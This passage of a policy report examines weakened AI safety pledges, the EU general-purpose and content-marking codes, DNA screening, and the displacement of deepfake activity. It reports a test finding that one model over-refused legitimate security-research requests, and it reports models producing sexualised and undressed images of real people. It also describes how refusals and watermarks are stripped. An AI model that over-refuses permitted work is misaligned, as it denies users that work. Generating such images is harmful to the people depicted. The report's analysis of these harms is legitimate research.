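In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

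Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on published policies, research and company disclosures, and on a survey that five companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. All the companies did worst on existential safety, or whether they could keep control of an AI system much more capable than today's.

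The grades depend on the reviewers' judgement, and several reviewers, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, have long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Reviewers more sceptical of those dangers might have given higher grades. The finding about pause commitments is more reliable, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy.

Mistral objected that the index penalises open models. It told Axios that businesses using its models decide how to fine-tune and deploy them, and can add the safety controls their work requires. It also argued that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everybody is itself a risk, and that open models subject to independent scrutiny are a check on that risk.

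Mistral has a point about deployment, because an index based on what developers disclose can't easily account for controls that a bank or hospital adds later. But customers who add controls are rarely the ones to worry about. Mistral could also have kept all its models open and still published a framework explaining how it decides which weights are safe to release. It didn't answer the survey either, which probably lowered its score. xAI also failed, even though it sells its leading models as a closed service, so openness isn't the only reason companies fail.

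### What best explains the retreat

Open models, closed rivals and ordinary commercial pressure would each be expected to weaken different promises.

The four companies weakened their promises to pause development, and open models do little to explain that. If open models were the main cause, companies would mostly relax their safeguards against misuse instead, one skill at a time as open models caught up, starting with hacking. A developer that stopped for two months in early 2026 would still have been ahead of the best open models when it resumed, but another closed developer could have overtaken it. Kaplan's remark about competitors blazing ahead most plausibly describes companies such as OpenAI and Google.

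Open models help explain the clauses about rivals' releases. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which showed how close an open developer could get to the leading companies. Google DeepMind and OpenAI introduced their clauses within the next three months. The timing only suggests a link, because Anthropic's footnote was older and the clauses also apply to closed rivals.

Commercial pressure is hard to separate from competition, since a rival's better model threatens a company mainly because customers and investors may prefer it. Google and Meta can fund AI research from advertising revenue, but they also weakened their commitments, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. Open models add to the pressure by offering similar capabilities at lower prices.

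Cost could also explain which new promises the companies chose. Within three months of the index, all four had signed the Joint Commitment, whose auditors and board committees cost little compared with a pause. They may also have wanted to head off stricter rules, although Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quoted the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to Meta's chief executive, who had begun thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, which left very little time to negotiate a costly limit.

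Competition between closed developers therefore best explains why companies dropped their promises to pause, though much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which look better blaming rivals than citing revenue. The effect of open models on safeguards against misuse should be easier to observe, since OpenAI's 2025 framework obliges it to announce publicly if it lowers its requirements because of another developer's release.

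## What do industry codes cover, and what does refusing to sign cost?

An AI company can stay out of a voluntary safety pledge without having to explain why. If it doesn't sign an EU code, it must still obey the law behind the code and find its own way to prove that it does. Codes with no such law behind them rely on pressure from customers and concern for reputation, which matter much less to some non-signatories than to others.

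### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is for developers of models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. It came out on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. The Transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model. The Copyright chapter sets out a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have reserved their rights. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few developers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm large enough to affect the whole EU market.

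The duties behind the code come from the AI Act and have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while other companies must show it another way. The Commission's *General FAQ* on signing suggests a "gap analysis", in which a company compares its measures with the code's. It also warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because regulators will know less about them. A company that refuses to sign may therefore still have to study the code and justify each departure from it.

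*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect smaller fines, and that the US government accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

### Who signed and who refused

The first 26 signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed despite its concern that the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe (Kroet, 2025, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*).

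Meta had refused two weeks earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, who said the code created legal uncertainties and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta could have signed only the chapters it accepted. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reports that the Commission had already said companies could opt out of the others. Elon Musk's xAI called the copyright rules overreach and signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency.

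No Chinese developer was among the first 26 signatories, and in September 2026 Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still not on the Commission's list. The list doesn't show whether they objected to the code or saw no use for it. The Act applies to them anyway if they offer their models in the EU, and publishing weights for people there to download counts as offering them.

By September the list had shrunk to 21 names, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. Eight of the original signatories were no longer listed, including Lawise and Humane Technology. Three companies had joined, including Black Forest Labs, a German developer that publishes open-weight image models. The Commission doesn't explain the departures. None of the eight was a leading model developer, so some may have concluded that the code had never applied to them.

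### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers under the AI Act on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so 3% would be almost $5 billion. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says the Commission prefers to start with informal technical talks and can use its formal powers if those aren't enough.

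Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that they went to more than 30 companies. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and mainly targeted companies that had skipped the voluntary talks or failed to publish a summary of their training data. If this account is right, some companies have already come under closer scrutiny for these omissions, but not for refusing to sign.

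The Commission can still question companies that sign. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents.

The AI Office may not be able to watch non-signatories as closely as the Commission's guidance implies. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the office had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. That is about one compliance official for each company that received a request. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, and that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The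 EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

### What the Act asks of open-source developers

Under the AI Act, developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, provide documentation to businesses that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

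To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and let anyone use, change and share the model without paying. Many models that people call open source don't meet these conditions. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that a licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires businesses with more than a certain number of users to get a separate licence. Meta's Llama 4 licence sets this limit at 700 million monthly users.

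The exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these developers justifies the exemption partly on the grounds that open models are already transparent. That is a good reason to exempt developers from paperwork, because a business that can inspect a model depends less on the developer's description of it. But publishing the weights doesn't make a dangerous model safer, and it prevents the developer from withdrawing the model later. Developers of open models with systemic risk therefore have the same duties as developers of closed ones to test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, although the duty to prevent theft makes little sense once anyone can download the weights.

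The Act presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold. The presumption therefore did not cover one of the strongest open models of its time, though the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

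These rules mostly don't apply to people who modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For V3, that would be about 10²⁴ operations. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who posts an "uncensored" version generally doesn't become a provider under the Act.

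Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues in *Free, Open, and Untouchable* that developers declare their own compliance, regulators can't verify it, and offshore developers face no meaningful consequences for ignoring the rules. The last claim is too strong for a company such as Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe and could lose that business. It is more accurate for a small foreign group with no European customers.

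### The code on marking AI-generated content

A second EU code, published on 10 June 2026, attracted many more signatories. It helps companies comply with Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark their output in a way that software can detect. Article 50 also requires professional users of these systems to visibly label deepfakes and some AI-generated text about matters of public interest. The code's first section covers marking, and its second covers labelling.

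About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission, and 266 by 18 November. Of these 266, 103 had signed the section on marking and 219 the section on labelling, so 56 had signed both. Many signatories are advertising agencies, news sites and small software firms, but Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the section on marking. Amazon, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax did not, although the Chinese computer maker Lenovo signed both sections.

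As with the first code, non-signatories still have to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* says they can expect more requests for information, mostly from national authorities, and perhaps a gap analysis.

### Why Meta signed one code and refused the other

Meta says it signed the marking code because it was already doing much of what the code calls for. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Reinisch (2026), Meta's head of European public policy, pointed out that the company had announced its approach to labelling AI-generated content in February 2024 and was working on shared standards with other companies. Reinisch also warned that too many different labels would overwhelm people and complicate regulation.

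The marking code covers a model's output, whereas the general-purpose code covers how a company trains its models, what it discloses about them and how it handles their dangers. Kaplan's complaint that the general-purpose code went beyond the Act is harder to make about the marking code, which clearly separates legal requirements from optional measures.

Meta may gain more than most companies when other firms sign a code on marking AI-generated images. Facebook and Instagram receive images made with every company's tools, and Meta can label them more easily if those companies mark them in a standard way. This benefit grows with each new signatory. By contrast, Meta gains little when a rival signs a general-purpose AI code and fills in a documentation form.

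The cost and content of the two codes explain Meta's different decisions better than fear of enforcement does, though timing could also have played a part. Meta refused the first code a year before the Commission could fine anyone, and signed the second a few days before the Commission gained that power. But the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which the first code covers, began on the same day, and Meta still hadn't signed that code in September.

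### Marking an image made at home

Signatories generally have to mark images, audio and video with both metadata and a watermark. The metadata is a digitally signed note attached to the file, and it is easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot. The watermark is a pattern in the content that software can find but people can't see or hear. Signatories also have to provide a free detector, and by February 2027 they have to make their detectors work together.

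A closed service can add both marks before the user receives the image, but the user of an open model controls every step. The code released with the first version of Stable Diffusion, an open image model from 2022, added a watermark after the model finished the picture, and users could turn this off by deleting a line of code.

A developer can instead train the model so that the watermark is part of every image it makes. In 2023, researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria showed how to do this with a method called Stable Signature. The next year, another group removed the watermark by fine-tuning the part of the model that produces the final image. Such watermarks would still appear in images made by the many users who never try to remove them.

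The first draft of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* suggested building marks into open models' weights during training, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). The human rights group WITNESS (2026) urged the drafters to keep that measure, but in the final text (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), model developers are only "encouraged" to do it. Signatories normally have to forbid users to remove metadata, but those using an open-source licence need only advise against it in the documentation. The drafters conceded that nobody can guarantee compliance downstream.

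Responsibility for an image also depends on who made the software. According to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, the Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50. But the marking duty falls on providers of AI systems, such as apps, and not on a developer that publishes only a model. If Kandinsky Lab publishes weights and a company turns them into a video app for Europeans, the company has to mark the videos. An advertising agency that uses the app to make a deepfake has to label it, but a private person who makes one for purely personal reasons doesn't. Santos and Castellanos (2026), in *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect*, consider this the most consequential exemption, because private individuals create many of the harmful deepfakes that go viral.

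Marks can still help someone judge an ordinary picture. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 pictures online are AI-generated, and 80% of those carry a mark that detectors always find. That leaves 400 unmarked AI-generated pictures among 8,000 real photographs, so an unmarked picture has about a 5% chance of being AI-generated, down from 20% before anyone checked. But a person who wants to deceive will choose a tool that leaves no mark. Almost all deliberate fakes could therefore be unmarked, and viewers who have learned to trust unmarked pictures may be easier to fool.

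A mark also does little to help the victim of a sexual deepfake, who is harmed even if every viewer knows it is fake. A rule against making such images has to apply to the tools used to make them.

### Pledges on child sexual abuse material

In April 2024, two American non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, persuaded a group of AI companies to adopt principles for keeping their models from producing sexual images of children. The first to sign included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Stability AI and Civitai, a site where people share image models, many of them altered versions of Stable Diffusion.

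Child sexual abuse material was already illegal in most countries, but few laws covered how developers should design models to avoid producing it. The companies promised to remove such images from training data, test whether their models could produce them, and keep checking after release. Hosts also promised to assess the models they offered. The promise about training data was important because in December 2023 Stanford researchers had found more than a thousand confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion.

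The guidance behind the pledges also recommends keeping pictures of children separate from adult sexual content during training, because a model trained on both can combine them. This safeguard can still work after a model is openly released, but it doesn't affect models people downloaded before the pledges.

Companies that signed agreed to publish their progress but face no penalty if they make none. Companies that refused mainly risked their reputation. xAI wasn't among the first signatories, and in January 2026 it faced public outrage and official investigations after its chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children. Signing wouldn't have prevented that reaction, because people were angry about the images. Still, a scandal may do slightly more damage to a company that didn't sign, because its competitors had promised to prevent one.

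The EU has since added a legal ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images, which was to apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An anonymous person who fine-tunes a model for that purpose was never likely to sign a pledge and has little reason to fear for their reputation, but does have reason to fear the police.

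### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order adopted a code long before AI developers did. A laboratory can send a supplier a genetic sequence and receive the DNA by post. In 2009, several suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed to check each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens, verify the customer's identity and keep records. No general law required this, although export controls and rules on particular pathogens covered some orders.

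The IGSC estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. Some non-members also screen their orders, but they don't have to, and a company that doesn't screen can save money. This is because screening software raises false alarms, which a biologist has to examine while the customer waits. Free screening tools have made screening less expensive, but someone still has to review the alarms.

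High market coverage is less reassuring here than for film roles, because an attacker needs only one supplier. Members' own checks are also imperfect. In a 2024 test cleared with the FBI, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. The fragments weren't dangerous in themselves. Thirty-six suppliers sent them, including some IGSC members, so getting every company to sign wouldn't have solved the problem.

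Open AI models make screening harder. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere used openly available protein-design models to create versions of known toxins that might still work but would be harder for screening software to detect. The software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Suppliers that screen orders could install the update, but it made no difference at suppliers that don't screen.

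The US government first tried to close this gap through the researchers it funds. In 2024, the White House told them to buy only from suppliers that screened, starting in spring 2025. A supplier could still have legally refused to screen, but it would have lost a large group of customers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace this framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version.

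The other approach is to require every supplier to screen. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose screening duties on companies selling synthetic DNA in the EU. In early 2026, US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department write binding screening rules. Both proposals build on practices that IGSC members had followed for years. Members also have a commercial reason to support them, since a law would make competitors that don't screen now pay for screening too.

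### The price of refusing

| Code | Law behind it | Cost to a company that refuses | Cost to an anonymous developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI code | AI Act | Its own proof of compliance, more requests and model tests | Close to nothing unless regulators can identify it |
| Marking code | AI Act, Article 50 | Much the same, mostly from national authorities | Close to nothing, and no labelling duty for purely personal use |
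| Child-safety pledges | Criminal law and, in the EU, a ban on some systems | Damage to its reputation | Nothing for refusing, but prosecution for illegal images |
| DNA screening | No general duty, though proposals exist | Lost customers who insist on screening | Not comparable, because a supplier needs a laboratory and has to ship its product |

In the ten-firm example, a firm stayed in a large agreement only if the penalty for leaving was at least as large as the net cost of its own restraint. The penalty for not signing the EU codes can be much smaller, because a company has to bear most of the cost of complying whether it signs or not. Extra paperwork can be enough to persuade a company to sign. Meta still refused to sign the general-purpose code, presumably because it thought signing would commit it to more than the Act required.

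Customers put similar pressure on DNA suppliers, but only if they care about screening. A university might refuse to buy from a supplier that doesn't screen, while a buyer who wants to avoid scrutiny would prefer one. A supplier that refuses to sign the code therefore loses its most careful customers and may attract the most dangerous ones.

An anonymous developer with no revenue could in theory owe the EU €15 million, but the Commission would first have to find out who and where the developer was. Inspectors can trace a DNA supplier more easily because it has to buy chemicals, run machines and ship a parcel for each order, while the developer of an open model only has to upload a file once.

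## Has restricted activity moved to outsiders?

An agreement has displaced an activity if signatories do less of it, outsiders do more, and the outsiders would not have done more anyway. The last condition is the hardest to check because AI tools keep getting cheaper and better, so outsiders would be using them more even without an agreement.

Suppose that studios bound by a contract used 60 Synthetics this year and would have used 100 without it. Unsigned producers used 90, up from 50 the year before, so they seem to have taken up all 40 roles that the studios gave up. But if cheaper tools alone would have raised their total to 80, the contract accounts for only 10 of those roles, and leakage is 25%. In general,

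Leakage = (O₁ − O₀) ÷ (S₀ − S₁)

where O is outsiders' activity and S is signatories' activity. The subscript 1 marks what happened under the agreement, and 0 marks what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe O₀ or S₀, so an analyst has to estimate them from earlier trends or from a similar activity that the agreement doesn't affect.

### Models of real people

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Civitai, the model-sharing site that had signed the child-safety pledges. Many of its files are LoRAs, small add-ons that teach an existing open image model a new style or a particular person's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on the site tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times between the site's opening in November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the people tagged as celebrities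 were barely known, including a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of about 2,000 models of real people examined more closely, 96% imitated women.

Civitai banned sexual images of real people from its pages but allowed models that could make them, as long as the sample pictures weren't sexual. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that, after payment companies objected, Civitai first stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find. Its card processor wasn't satisfied, and the site had to stop taking card payments on 23 May 2025 (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* carried the announcement). The same month, Civitai banned all models of real people, citing the payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe.

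Civitai was then in a similar position to a signatory, because it had accepted a rule that other sites hadn't. Its users started copying the models before the rule took effect. They organised on the chat service Discord, and one shared a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the banned models had reappeared there. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 of them.

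The reporter, Emanuel Maiberg, could trace the copies because Wagner and Cetinic (2025) had catalogued Civitai's models, including each file's digital fingerprint, in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. On Hugging Face the copies had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for an actress's name wouldn't find them. The archivists ran a separate website where people could look up a deleted model and follow a link to its copy.

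This evidence meets the third condition unusually well. The archivists were copying the files because Civitai was about to delete them, so these uploads would probably not have happened without the ban. Hugging Face had also hosted few such models before. In December 2024, Hawkins and colleagues found 197 among the more widely used Stable Diffusion and Flux models there, compared with 1,884 on Civitai. But they searched by name and description, which would have missed disguised files.

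### How much use moved with the models

About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared by July 2025, but the share of use that moved could be much higher or lower. Downloads on Civitai were very uneven. In Hawkins and colleagues' data, the 100 most popular celebrity models made up 0.3% of the total but about 10% of the downloads. If the archivists saved the popular models first, a tenth of the files could have met far more than a tenth of the demand.

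On the other hand, casual users may have given up. Civitai had let people browse by tag and make images on the site, whereas the copies were hidden behind generic names and a second website. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would make it significantly harder to produce non-consensual pornography, "at least temporarily". The ban also ended Civitai's supply of new models, which had reached almost 2,400 a month by December 2024. An archive can't replace that supply, but anyone with 20 photographs of a person and a powerful gaming card can train a new model in about 15 minutes.

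Many users went to another site, Tensor.Art, which had a button for importing models from Civitai. About seven weeks later, in July, Tensor.Art disabled the button and restricted both pornography and celebrity models, citing demands from card organisations and regulators, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025). Payment companies could put pressure on each outsider that users moved to, as long as it needed to take cards. Downloading a model from Hugging Face is free, so they had no payment to block.

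Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. A week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still up, including one aimed at sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. Hugging Face removed some of the models, but not all, after Transformer sent it a list of their addresses. It didn't ban the few users who had uploaded most of the models. Its head of communications said the team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and asked people to report what they found.

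A year later, the non-profit AI Forensics audited Hugging Face's Spaces, free web pages where visitors can run a model without installing it. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports that 3% of the popular Spaces they checked screened the model's output and none screened users' requests. Seven of the nine leading image-editing models undressed a clothed woman in an AI-generated test picture when given a six-word prompt. The researchers also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which logged requests and returned only an error message. Of 1,081 requests in a week, 73% were sexual, and most of those asked the model to undress or sexualise the person in a photograph.

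Much of this activity would have grown on Hugging Face whatever Civitai did, so not all of it is leakage from Civitai. Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable person. An image editor works from a single photograph, so the user doesn't need a model trained on the victim, and Civitai's ban on such models had become partly irrelevant.

The audit prompted a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). According to the letter, Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers had adopted and said it was working on it, but added that it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked what the company had tried.

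### What happened when a deepfake site closed

A statistical study of a related case provides more evidence about activity, as opposed to files. MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down in early May 2025 after losing a service provider. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made publishing such images a federal crime. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, asked whether posting rose on three other websites as a result.

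They used a method called synthetic control. For each website, they took the sections devoted to other kinds of pornography and found the weighted mix that best matched the deepfake section's weekly activity before the events. That mix then served as an estimate of what the deepfake section would have done without them:

Gap in week t = Yₜ − (w₁X₁ₜ + w₂X₂ₜ + … + wₙXₙₜ)

Here Y is posts in the deepfake section, each X is posts in one of the other sections, and the weights w add up to 1. To see whether a gap could be chance, they repeated the exercise for each other section as if it had been the one affected, and checked whether the deepfake section stood out.

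Restricted activity moved to all three websites, though not in every category. One forum, which the researchers don't name, averaged 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors a week than estimated. A second gained 103 posts a week in its "AI-generated" category, with no significant change under "Fakes" or "Celebrities". The "Adult Requests" board of 4chan, an anonymous message board, gained about 3,300 posts a week. The researchers read a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, and 86% requested deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, classmates and colleagues.

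Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved the activity elsewhere. Activity did rise elsewhere, but some of the increase probably has another cause. MrDeepfakes had received 48,734 posts in about seven years, or some 130 a week. Even if it was several times busier at the end, its closure probably displaced fewer posts than the first forum alone gained. Activity on that forum had also begun to rise in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote, around the time of a British deadline for websites to assess illegal content.

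Better tools are the obvious alternative explanation, and the method can't rule them out. A new image model makes deepfakes easier to produce but doesn't help with other kinds of pornography, so it would open the same gap as displacement. The study also covers a closure and a law together, not a voluntary rule, and Civitai's ban came during the period it measures. It does show that, at least on these three websites, the closure and the new law did not cause a lasting fall in deepfake posting.

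### Chinese short dramas

AI has taken over the production of Chinese micro-dramas, which come in episodes of about 90 seconds. Caixin's *How AI Took Over China's Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026) reports that producers released about 128,000 titles in the first quarter of 2026, and that 122,000 of them, just over 95%, were AI-made. A year earlier, almost none were. Government figures in *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026) show an average of about 1,600 new AI titles a day over the first half of the year, so the pace rose in the spring.

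AI makes micro-dramas much cheaper to produce, though estimates of the savings vary with quality. Fang Liqi, who produces both live-action and AI dramas, said that a live-action drama in a modern setting costs 300,000 to 400,000 yuan ($44,000 to $59,000) and an AI version just over 100,000 (Zhao, 2026, *Micro-dramas reshape China's film economy*). One firm told CNN that five people could make a 120-minute drama of ordinary quality in about a week for 15,000 yuan, or $2,200 (McCarthy and Jiang, *Quiet on set. How AI transformed China's microdrama scene*).

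Actors lost work within weeks. One 24-year-old in Hengdian, the country's main film town, told McCarthy and Jiang that she had filmed on seven days in June, down from about 25 a month in the spring. Others were offered 300 yuan a day for leading roles that used to pay thousands. *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* (Chen, 2026) cites figures from the state broadcaster showing that by July, average pay had fallen by more than half for leading actors and by more than 80% for mid-tier ones. In October, China Daily's *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (2026) reported that AI-generated performers had since spread to advertising.

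The 95% figure exaggerates how much live-action work disappeared. Caixin puts the quarter's total at nearly four times the previous year's, so most of the AI titles can't have replaced live-action ones. Some of the AI titles were also cartoons. An executive in Xi'an gave Caixin a better guide, estimating that live-action production had fallen by 70% to 80%.

AI wasn't the only cause of that fall either. ByteDance owns Hongguo, one of the main micro-drama platforms. In 2025 Hongguo guaranteed producers 200,000 to 350,000 yuan for each title, often enough to cover the whole cost. It cancelled those guarantees for mid-tier live-action producers in late February 2026, the same month that ByteDance launched its AI video model, Seedance 2.0. Fang said that many companies that had relied on the guarantees closed. The two causes are hard to separate, since a platform has less reason to subsidise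 live-action dramas once it can get AI ones for a fraction of the price. Hongguo's head of quality, Wei Qintao, thinks people have "over-worried or over-interpreted" the effect of AI, but he may not be impartial, since ByteDance sells Seedance.

The case is limited as evidence about partial agreements because there was no agreement for anyone to leave. China has no independent actors' union that bargains with studios, and its producers had no clause like SAG-AFTRA's to escape. The closest thing to a union in Zhao's account is a local actors' association with more than 1,000 members, which finds them work, trains them and helps in disputes. Without signatories, S₀, S₁ and leakage are undefined.

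The other limit is that Seedance 2.0 is a closed model, so open weights didn't set off the change. ByteDance could in principle impose conditions on every producer who uses the model, but it had little reason to, since it earns money from the model, the cloud computing, the platform and the advertising.

The case does show how producers behave when no agreement restricts them and the format is cheap to make. They switched to AI almost at once, and competition soon took away much of the gain. One student entrepreneur's team started in April at 1,000 yuan per finished minute and was accepting 150 a few months later. The same could happen in American micro-dramas, where the actors' contract is weakest, but the case isn't evidence that Hollywood work moved to China. Chinese short dramas were already spreading abroad before AI took over their production. Worldwide revenue from short-drama apps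 had nearly quadrupled in the year to early 2025.

Later figures from China may be even harder to interpret because the state has intervened. *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions* (Jiang, 2026) reported in November that the broadcasting regulator had promised to support live-action dramas and act against the unauthorised use of people's faces and voices.

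### American companies and Chinese models

Chinese developers are the most important outsiders to the AI companies' safety pledges, and American businesses have taken up their models quickly. OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach hundreds of models through one account, published a study of its traffic with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in December 2025. The study found that Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly traffic rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, with an average of about 13% over the year.

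These shares are weak evidence about the market as a whole. OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare and switch models, while large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. More than half the spending on OpenRouter came from outside North America. The study also measured text processed rather than money spent, which favours cheap models.

The evidence from individual companies is clearer. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service agent because it was good, fast and cheap. In March 2026 the company behind Cursor, a popular American programming tool, released a model called Composer 2. It did not confirm that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 until a user spotted Kimi's name. According to Cursor, about a quarter of the computing power used to make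 the finished model went into Kimi, and the rest into Cursor's own training.

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the trend of US companies using Chinese open-weight models, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker as examples. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, companies choose these models because they are cheap and easy to customise, and because they work well. The chairs consider this a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They warn that removing them later would take years.

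None of these reasons has much to do with safety pledges. The pledges add almost nothing to the price of using Claude or GPT, and Airbnb doesn't need a model that will help with cyberattacks. Cursor needed weights it could train further, which the leading closed developers don't offer for their best models. Those developers had commercial reasons to keep the weights private long before they signed anything. A cheap model also still has to be good at the job. The OpenRouter study found that a model costing 10% less had less than 1% more use on average.

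Safeguards could plausibly drive customers away in security research, where Claude Opus 4.7 refused far more requests than GLM-5.2 did in SaferAI's tests. A company that tests its clients' defences might switch models for that reason alone, and its work would then count as leakage. Nobody has published a count of such companies.

For now, the case shows how easily customers can switch models. Cursor's users were working with a Chinese model before most of them knew it. If the signatories agreed to a restriction that hurt their business, such as withholding a skill that ordinary businesses want, they should expect to lose those customers within months. The pledges they have made so far restrict them too little to test this.

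### Hollywood jobs

Hollywood has lost many jobs since the unions began bargaining over AI, though the timing alone is not enough to establish a link. Employment in film and sound recording in Los Angeles County fell from about 142,000 at the end of 2022 to about 100,000 two years later. FilmLA, which handles the region's filming permits, counted 36,792 days of location shooting in 2022 and 19,694 in 2025, a fall of 46%.

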